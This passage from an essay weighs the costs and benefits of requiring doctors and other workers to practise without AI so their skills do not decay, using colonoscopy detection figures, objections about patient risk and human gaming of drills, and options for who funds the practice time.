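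The calculation also gives every detection equal weight. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, AI is particularly good at finding very small polyps, but it is unclear whether finding more of them reduces deaths from cancer. The review also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps with AI, which may add costs and anxiety without preventing cancer. The five forgone detections could therefore matter less than they appear to, but so may the three that practice saves.

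The calculation so far assumes that practice helps only when AI is unavailable. If practice also helps doctors notice what the AI misses, it would raise detection in the other 850 cases too. In the 5-point example, an increase of 0.24 percentage points in those cases, or one extra patient in 425, would make up the clinic's shortfall of two detections. With the pooled trial figure, the increase would have to be 0.6 points, or about one patient in 170. The 1996 experiment makes such an improvement plausible, but it involved engine monitoring, and nobody has measured the effect in colonoscopy. Whether the requirement helps or harms patients overall depends largely on the size of that effect.

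### Objections to compulsory practice

Patients whose doctors work without AI take a risk for the benefit of later patients. Hospitals already accept a similar trade-off when they let trainees operate under supervision. With scans, a clinic can largely avoid this risk by running the AI after the doctor has given an answer, or by using old cases whose outcomes it knows. Budzyń and colleagues responded to the worry about withholding AI in colonoscopy by noting that many observational studies had found no benefit from using it.

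These replies fail if AI is far better than the doctor and nothing checks the doctor's answer. In Microsoft's test on hard cases, the AI outscored the physicians by 47 percentage points. If that gap held for real patients, requiring doctors to diagnose 10% of them without AI would mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Doctors in that position should practise on past cases instead.

Required practice can also become a formality. A doctor can click through a first judgment in two seconds, and a programmer can spend a mandatory day without AI on trivial fixes. "The moment it becomes ceremony, we've lost," an engineer told Ehsan and colleagues. Participants in those workshops suggested using existing quality dashboards to track how many drills people completed, but this wouldn't show whether they had learned anything. It would be better to record whether first judgments were correct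 and discuss the errors. Aviation has a similar dispute over whether requiring pilots to fly manually does more good than encouraging them to.

One oncologist in the study used a more promising trigger, reviewing a case with the AI off after approving three of its plans in a row without real scrutiny. The 1996 experiment had a similar rule for one group, which had to take manual control only when its monitoring slipped. But people who know about such a trigger can avoid it by waiting a minute before they approve.

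People can game tests too, particularly when they grade themselves. The Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, and the doctors estimated the size. That was reasonable for research, but a doctor whose job depended on the result could round a polyp up. The adenoma detection rate is harder to manipulate because a laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. An employer can also mix test scans with known answers into the ordinary workload.

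If a doctor's true detection rate is 28.4%, chance alone can move the result of 100 procedures by about nine percentage points in either direction. A clinic couldn't reliably detect a 6-point fall in one doctor's rate from a test of that size. It could pool results across doctors or test everyone on the same set of difficult images. A single bad result may still be due to chance, so it is a better reason to give a doctor more practice than to punish them.

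Workers who want to use AI for everything also object that these rules limit their freedom. An opt-in rule lets each worker choose whether to use AI, but requiring a fixed share of work without it takes away part of that choice. The best justification is the public's interest in competent overseers, which neither the worker nor the employer fully takes into account. That justifies a requirement for someone who checks cancer scans, but not for someone who writes advertisements in which mistakes do little harm. Requiring people to make their own judgment before consulting AI restricts them less, because they can still use it on every task. Any of these rules would need exceptions for people who depend on AI because of a disability, such as a programmer who can't type.

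### Who might pay for practice

A clinic that pays for its doctors to stay in practice without AI bears the whole cost, but when they leave, their skill benefits patients elsewhere. Each employer therefore has a reason to spend too little on practice and hire people whom other employers have kept in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues identify related market failures that lead companies to invest too little in AI that builds human expertise, and they propose public investment in health care and education. They write about the design of AI tools, but their argument also applies to time spent working without AI.

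In health care, governments and insurers are the most obvious candidates to fund practice without AI. They already pay for procedures at many clinics and often bear the later cost of a missed cancer, whichever clinic missed it. They could pay for protected practice time, or for a shared library of test images that would be too expensive for each clinic to build. Professional bodies could require workers to pass a test without AI to keep their licence. This rule would apply to every employer equally, but workers might have to pay for the test themselves.

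Employers can also pay for training together. Hollywood companies already fund training for showrunners under their contract with the Writers Guild, even though those showrunners may later work for a competitor. Hospitals or software companies could contribute to a similar fund in proportion to how much AI they use. AI vendors could supply simulators and records of their systems' failures. They would probably pass the cost on to their customers, though, and might prefer not to publicise the worst mistakes.

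Some of the money could come from the time AI saves. Participants in Ehsan and colleagues' workshops wanted their hospital to use that time for manual practice and peer review. If staff did 10% of plans by hand, the hospital would give up about a tenth of the time saved. But one administrator said the board wanted a 20% rise in productivity, more than the AI's 15% improvement in planning speed, so the board's plans left no time to spare.
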